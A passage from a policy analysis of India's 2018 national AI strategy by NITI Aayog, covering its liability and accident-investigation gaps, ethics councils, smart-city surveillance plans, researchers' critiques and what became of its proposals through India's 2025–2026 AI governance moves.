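NITI Aayog opens the security passage by arguing that the debate should move from establishing who is liable to finding the component that failed and preventing a repeat. This is a better idea than any of its liability proposals. It cites aviation, which it says became relatively safe because investigators examined every accident and decided what to do next. But the framework it then proposes is entirely about liability. The framework includes no investigator for AI accidents, no duty to report them and no duty to keep the records an investigator would need.

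One such investigation, in the United States, had already produced findings useful to other carmakers, regardless of who paid for the accident. In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's "autopilot" died when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. According to Silverman and colleagues, the federal road-safety regulator found no defect in the system's design or performance. It established that autopilot was not built to detect crossing traffic, so the driver had to watch the road continually, and that he had had time to brake. The regulator was also working on a scheme for companies to share data so they could learn from one another's errors. NITI Aayog cites Tesla's cruise control as a "prime example" of assistive AI and calls this combination of driver and machine "much safer" than unassisted driving, but it gives no figures and does not mention the crash.

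The aircraft analogy also needs some adapting, because a missed tumour is harder to notice than a crash. The scan looks healthy until the patient falls ill, and by then the developer may have updated the model. Nobody can reconstruct the error without the original image, the model's output and a record of which version produced it. The error may also occur without a broken component, since a model may work as designed on one hospital's scanners and badly on another's. The safe harbours could have helped if NITI Aayog had offered them only to companies that reported failures and kept the records needed to investigate them.

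Abraham and colleagues wanted compulsory kill switches for all "kinetic" AI systems (those that act physically, such as robots and vehicles) and a human in the loop wherever a system poses significant risks to safety or human rights. The strategy recommends neither of these more direct controls. Both have limits, since a car that simply shuts down on a highway is dangerous, and the Tesla driver was the human in the loop. Still, a rule could require the system to stop safely and the supervisor to have time to react. Abraham and colleagues also pointed out that the strategy leaves out defence, although India was chairing the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that year.

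NITI Aayog describes India as an "ideal test-bed" and a "playground" where companies can develop products for other emerging economies. Abraham and colleagues' more serious objection is that, without a strong regulatory framework, Indians could become test subjects for technologies with unknown effects. The liability proposals make this worse, because people harmed by a failed experiment would bear more of the losses themselves.

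The strategy's table of government actions does not include accident investigation or any of the liability proposals, so no part of the government would have had the job of pursuing them.

### Ethics councils and the sustainability centre

The table does include ethics councils. NITI Aayog proposes one at each CORE and ICTAI. The councils would form a consortium to define standard practices and monitor whether the centres follow them. NITI Aayog doesn't say who would appoint the members, whether they could stop a project or whether they would publish their findings. Each council would be part of an institution it was supposed to oversee, and companies would lead some of those institutions. NITI Aayog also praises Britain's national £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation but does not propose an Indian equivalent.

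The councils' standards would be "on the lines of OpenAI charter", a short statement of principles that OpenAI, an American AI company, had published two months earlier. The charter is an odd model because it concerns how OpenAI means to develop artificial general intelligence, which would match or outdo people at most kinds of work. It offers little help with the practical standards a council must set, such as how many tumours a scan-reading system may miss.

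The other proposed body is the Centre for Studies on Technological Sustainability. On page 55, its task is to address access to finance, social sustainability and global competitiveness, and its detailed duties include recommending changes to products "for a better market penetration", improving pricing models and organising conferences. On page 93, its task still includes social sustainability and competitiveness, but "ethics, privacy, legal aspects" replace access to finance. NITI Aayog does not explain the change. If page 93 is the final version, the centre would both promote AI products and examine their ethics, but its detailed duties would cover only the promotion.

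### Advanced AI

NITI Aayog defines general AI as AI that can complete a wide range of tasks in a wide range of environments, and reports that most experts thought it was "a long way off". That was a fair summary of expert opinion in 2018. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics.

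NITI Aayog made general AI a research aim despite its distance. It suggests the subject for the COREs and puts it first on the list for a proposed international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. To its credit, it also lists explainable AI and ethics for the laboratory, and it welcomes OpenAI's mission to find a path to "safe artificial general intelligence". But it never says what might make general AI unsafe, or suggests research on keeping such a system under human control. A country proposing to fund the technology could at least have put that problem on the research list, even though a discussion paper could not have solved it in 2018.

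The phrase "Safety-Critical AI" occurs once, on page 88. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill someone, as with a car's brakes. The strategy lists the subject as a kind of privacy research, between privacy by design and multi-party computation. This looks like a drafting error. The table of government actions then mentions the privacy research but not safety-critical AI.

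### Surveillance in smart cities

The strategy's boldest surveillance plans are in its chapter on smart cities. On page 40, NITI Aayog describes command centres with "sophisticated surveillance systems" that could monitor people's movements and watch for crime. Other systems would collect information from social media and predict activities that might disturb the peace. These are "use cases", not formal recommendations, but NITI Aayog presents them as benefits and attaches no conditions. The ethics chapter does not discuss state surveillance.

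NITI Aayog justifies surveillance on grounds of public safety. It calls Indian cities "hotbeds for a range of crimes" and hopes that AI can also prevent disasters in crowds, citing an experiment to predict stampedes at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. These aims are legitimate, but they call for different data. Predicting a stampede requires data on how tightly people are packed, but not on who they are.

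As evidence, NITI Aayog states that crime in Surat, a city in Gujarat with a network of more than 600 cameras, fell by 27% after "AI powered safety systems" came into use. It gives no source, period or list of the crimes counted, and does not compare Surat with anywhere else. If the crime rate had fallen by 20% over the same period in similar cities without such systems, AI might account for only seven of the 27 percentage points. A rise in recorded crime can also mislead. Basu (2019), a researcher at CIS, noted that American police judged crime-prediction software a success because they found more crime in the areas it marked as high-risk, but this was partly because they had sent more officers there.

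Abraham and colleagues objected that the proposed surveillance conflicts with constitutional standards of due process and with the criminal law principle that police need reasonable grounds for suspecting someone. They added that it can interfere with privacy, free expression and freedom of assembly, and that courts would struggle to examine how the systems reach their results. They wanted NITI Aayog to insist that any surveillance be lawful and consistent with international human rights norms. They credited NITI Aayog with recognising the effect on privacy, but the strategy's pages on smart cities never mention privacy.

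A hypothetical example shows why predictions can fail to meet the standard of reasonable suspicion. Suppose police scan five million social media accounts for people likely to join a riot, and 500 of the account holders will join one. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 450 future rioters and about 50,000 other people. Fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will join a riot, so a flag alone is hardly a reasonable ground for suspecting anyone.

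The Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment already offered a test for which uses are acceptable. As Basu explains, it allows the state to infringe privacy only if a law authorises the infringement, it is necessary for a clearly defined aim, and the means are proportionate, restricting rights as little as possible. Counting a crowd at the Kumbh Mela to prevent a stampede could probably pass, given a suitable law. Tracking movements across a whole city for the "general security of the residents" would be much harder to defend, because almost any amount of surveillance would serve so broad an aim.

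## How researchers judged the paper, and what became of its proposals

### Comparative studies

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues surveyed government and corporate initiatives in Australia, China, Europe, India and the United States. They found that the strategy and a 2018 report by the commerce ministry's AI Task Force both mention ethics but do not engage meaningfully with fundamental rights, fairness, inclusion or the limits of data-driven decisions. They also thought the private sector had heavily influenced both documents, while civil society and academics rarely, if ever, had a say.

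The survey is a set of expert summaries without scores, and its authors chose countries they already knew. The India chapter is about a page long and judges both documents in two sentences, neither of which cites a passage as evidence. One co-author, the Bangalore lawyer Vidushi Marda, had already argued in a 2018 journal article that Indian policy treated the limits of data-driven decisions as an afterthought, so the survey does not independently confirm her criticism.

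The verdict is correct about rights, since NITI Aayog attached no conditions to its surveillance plans. It is a little harsh about fairness, because the ethics chapter rejects the idea that a large data set is automatically neutral. The strategy's acknowledgements largely support the point about influence.

The Indian paper looks less unusual beside what Daly and colleagues report about other governments. Members of the Austrian government had openly considered selling citizens' data to the highest bidder to attract researchers, a cruder idea than the National AI Marketplace. The EU's expert group, the OECD and several Chinese bodies published their principles only in 2019, and none of these had legal force. In June 2018 it was therefore more realistic to expect a list of principles from India than enforceable AI rules. A European ethics group had proposed such a list that March, and a British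 parliamentary committee had suggested five principles.

Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, use a more systematic method. They score all of a country's official documents together on a fixed scale, tie each score to a specific provision and record what evidence is missing. India is one of their eight cases. They assess legal force separately from detail, because a voluntary guideline can explain a practice better than a statute and still carry no penalty. The 2018 paper has no legal force, since it creates no approval procedure, audit duty or penalty. This is a weak criticism of a discussion paper from a body that cannot make rules, though it matters for anyone who mistakes the paper for regulation. The framework covers only official documents, not their enforcement, and it stops at 15 August 2026, before the Indian government's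 latest change of direction.

CIS, whose researchers had criticised the 2018 strategy in detail, responded more favourably to NITI Aayog's 2020 draft on responsible AI. In *Comments on the Working Document*, Mohandas, Basu and Tandon called the draft a "significant statement of intent" because it accepted that AI must meet constitutional responsibilities. They added that it built on the 2018 strategy, which they thereby credited as a starting point but not for its own treatment of ethics.

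### NITI Aayog's papers of 2020 to 2022

NITI Aayog followed a better procedure for its 2020 draft than it had in 2018. It prepared the *Working Document* (2020) for an expert consultation on 21 July and gave everyone else until 20 August to send comments.

The final version came in two parts. The first, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India*, appeared in February 2021 and has seven principles: safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and protection of positive human values. NITI Aayog derived them from the constitution and from the Supreme Court's doctrine of constitutional morality, which puts the constitution's values above prevailing social attitudes. The court relied on this doctrine in 2018 when it decriminalised gay sex. Applied to AI, the doctrine would give officials grounds to reject a biased model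 even if most local people shared the bias.

Some of the principles fill gaps in the 2018 ethics chapter. The chapter had named no Indian group at risk, but the non-discrimination principle lists caste, religion, sex and place of birth, among others. The transparency principle would open a system's design and functioning to outside audit "to the extent possible", where the chapter had offered only explanations. Under the seventh principle, which is the weakest, AI should not disturb social harmony "in any way". A ministry could use that wording against a system that revealed caste discrimination in schools.

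The document also describes a working version of the stampede warning that the strategy had suggested. At the 2019 Kumbh Mela in Prayagraj, 1,100 cameras raised an alert whenever crowd density passed a threshold.

NITI Aayog limited its principles to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and expressly excluded general AI. It had made general AI a research aim in 2018 without discussing the dangers, and it did not discuss them in the principles either.

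The second part, on enforcement, followed in August. In *Approach Document for India*, Satish and Syal (2021) proposed stricter regulation where an AI system is more likely to cause harm. Regulators could use sandboxes (supervised trials) to find out how risky a system is, and leave low-risk uses to self-regulation. This partly answers CIS's objection that the 2018 paper did not single out critical uses such as healthcare. Satish and Syal also list manipulated training data, deceptive inputs and model theft, attacks that the 2018 paper had overlooked. They point out that a system can be highly accurate overall and still fail on other measures, which is the problem with judging the dropout model by a single figure.

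They wanted an independent Council for Ethics and Technology to advise regulators and write model guidelines. Its role would have been only advisory, but it would have been more independent than the ethics councils proposed in the 2018 strategy, which were to sit inside the research centres they monitored.

Their most practical proposal was to require companies that sell AI to the public sector to follow responsible AI practices. A government can do this without waiting for Parliament. For example, a state education department could refuse to pay for a model that predicts which students will drop out until the seller reported how many dropouts it missed in each group of students.

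In November 2022 NITI Aayog applied its principles to facial recognition, using DigiYatra as its case study. DigiYatra lets air passengers use their faces instead of documents at airport checks. NITI Aayog accepted that government uses of the technology must satisfy the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, which the strategy's smart-cities chapter did not address. DigiYatra was a fairly easy case, though, because passengers are supposed to be able to opt out, unlike people who walk past a police camera.

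### What became of each proposal

Later events are weak evidence of the 2018 paper's influence. The Srikrishna Committee was already drafting a data protection law when the paper came out, and governments around the world bought AI processors after chatbots became popular in late 2022. A proposal that lapsed was not necessarily poor, since the ministry responsible may have had other priorities. The outcomes are better evidence of which proposals were specific enough to carry out.

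| Proposal in 2018 | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law | Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and the government issued rules under it | Act August 2023; rules November 2025; main duties due May 2027 |
| Privacy rules for individual sectors | The telecom regulator drafted guidelines on responsible AI, a related but different subject | October 2026 |
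| Ethics councils at research centres | The government chose national bodies instead, including an AI Safety Institute | 2025–2026 |
| Negligence test, safe harbours and proportionate damages | No AI liability law; the government was reviewing the subject | Review reported July 2026 |
| AIRAWAT | A machine of that name went into service in Pune | 2023 |
| Cheap computing for start-ups | The IndiaAI Mission obtained over 38,000 graphics processors through private suppliers | 2024–2026 |
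| National AI Marketplace | AIKosh, a government platform, offers data sets and models but is not a market | March 2025 |
| Fellowships and training | The government funded students and opened training labs | Figures from February 2026 |

### The data protection law

The data protection law took five years to pass. The Srikrishna Committee submitted a draft bill in July 2018, weeks after the strategy came out. The government introduced its own version in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 and passed a much shorter Act in August 2023. Daly and colleagues had criticised the earlier bill for neglecting inferred data, meaning information that a system works out about someone, such as a student's probability of dropping out.

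The Act includes much of what NITI Aayog recommended. It requires consent for most uses of personal data, limits that consent to the data needed for a stated purpose, and allows penalties of up to INR 250 crore. It covers the government as well as companies, but section 17 lets the central government exempt any state agency on grounds such as security and public order. NITI Aayog justified the surveillance plans in its smart-cities chapter on much the same grounds, so the Act may not restrict them at all.

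A less obvious exception, in Section 7, lets the state use certain data without fresh consent to provide benefits and services. If Andhra Pradesh ran its dropout model under the Act, it could argue that counselling is such a service. The rules would still require it to use only necessary data and make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate. But under the Act, the rights to see and correct data depend on consent, so parents who had never consented might have neither. They would also have no right to an explanation of the score, a right NITI Aayog had praised in French law.

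Companies will have to report data breaches, as EPIC recommended in 2018, and people can complain to a new Data Protection Board. But the Act weakens redress in one respect. It repeals the provision of the Information Technology Act that let victims claim compensation from companies with negligent security, and the new penalties go to the state.

The rules of November 2025 set up the Board at once. Consent managers, services that let people give and withdraw consent, could register a year later. Under the timetable published with the rules, the main duties and rights take effect in May 2027, almost nine years after the strategy called for a law. India Briefing's guide *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) treats the 2000 and 2023 Acts together as the compliance framework for AI.

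### Computing, data and skills

The government followed the AIRAWAT proposal more closely than any other and kept its name, which makes NITI Aayog's influence hard to doubt. C-DAC, a state computing agency, installed the machine in Pune, and in May 2023 it ranked 75th on the Top500 list of supercomputers. Together with an older system, it had a peak capacity of 410 AI petaflops, well above NITI Aayog's target of 100. The peak was only about 13 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic that the Top500 uses, so measuring in "AI petaflops" makes a machine look much more powerful. PIB still listed AIRAWAT among India's working systems in February 2026.

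Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved in March 2024 with about INR 10,372 crore over five years, the government invites companies to supply processors at an agreed price instead of building one pooled machine. That price was nearly INR 115 per processor-hour, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). At that rate, a start-up would pay about INR 83 lakh, before any subsidy, to run 100 processors continuously for 30 days. NITI Aayog correctly predicted that start-ups would need affordable computing, but it did not foresee that large language models would drive the demand.

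The marketplace fared less well. AIKosh lets people find data sets and models, but a diagnostic centre cannot use it to sell scans at an open price, which was the point of the original plan. Privacy has received more attention. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reported that the IT ministry launched a handbook in October 2026 on sharing data for AI training under the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). The handbook does not oblige anyone to use it. NITI Aayog had published the first DEPA draft in 2020 and built it around consent managers, which gave people a way to withdraw consent that the marketplace plan lacked.

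On skills, PIB reported that government programmes were supporting 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and had created 570 data labs. The labs' courses include data annotation, which NITI Aayog had hoped would employ large numbers of people. The PhD students outnumber the 386 researchers counted in 2018, but they have yet to finish their degrees, and the figure does not show whether India has gained influential researchers.

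### Liability and the 2025 guidelines

Parliament has not adopted NITI Aayog's liability framework, and its law on ordinary products takes the opposite approach. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, generally without requiring an injured buyer to prove carelessness. The Act defines a product as a physical thing, so it probably covers a driverless car's brakes more clearly than a scan-reading model sold as software.

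In November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which recommend graded liability. A company's liability would depend on what it does, how risky the system is and whether it took proper care. This approach draws finer distinctions than a single negligence test, but it does not settle who pays when a careful developer's model misses a tumour.

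The guidelines go further than the 2018 paper in dealing with accidents. The ministry wants a national database of AI incidents, with protection from punishment for those who report them. If hospitals reported tumours that an AI system had missed, the database could reveal a fault that no single hospital had seen often enough to notice. But reporting would be voluntary, and a hospital that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to report.

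The guidelines rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures to address bias, explainability and privacy. Systems should be "understandable by design", and companies should reduce bias and protect vulnerable groups, but the guidelines create no new penalties. An AI Governance Group would coordinate ministries with help from an expert committee, and the AI Safety Institute would test systems and study risks. The institute could do some of the research on safety-critical AI that the 2018 paper mentioned only once.

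The ministry took its seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. NITI Aayog had published its own seven in 2021, so the ministry's choice suggests that NITI Aayog's direct influence had faded. One trace of it remained in "AI for All", which the law firm AZB & Partners describes in *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) as the policy vision that the guidelines advance.

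### The planned AI law

In 2026 the government began to move beyond voluntary measures. It set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group to coordinate ministries and regulators. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would argue for a single legal framework covering developers of language models and chatbots. By July the government was reviewing AI companies' liability and safe harbour rules, according to Ojha's (2026) Hindi-language report *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!*. It was also considering a risk framework that companies would have to follow when launching new AI services in India.

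On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days. Business Standard quoted him as saying that industry would have to undertake "a bulk of these regulations", which recalls NITI Aayog's reliance on self-regulation. He also announced that only approved companies would be able to bid for government AI projects. This uses the state's buying power, as Satish and Syal had recommended, but approving a company is not the same as testing its product, so an approved supplier could still sell a model that predicts dropouts but misses most of those in one group.

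Two weeks later Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that only months before, the government had said a law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage. Individual regulators were not waiting for a law. On 30 October the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) presents them as a roadmap for AI governance in India.

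Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that an Indian AI law should borrow the European Union's risk-based design and hold the state to the same standard as business. The second proposal would be harder to achieve, given the exemptions in the data protection Act. It would also matter more to the students in Andhra Pradesh, because a government collected their data.

The 30 days ended in early November without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).
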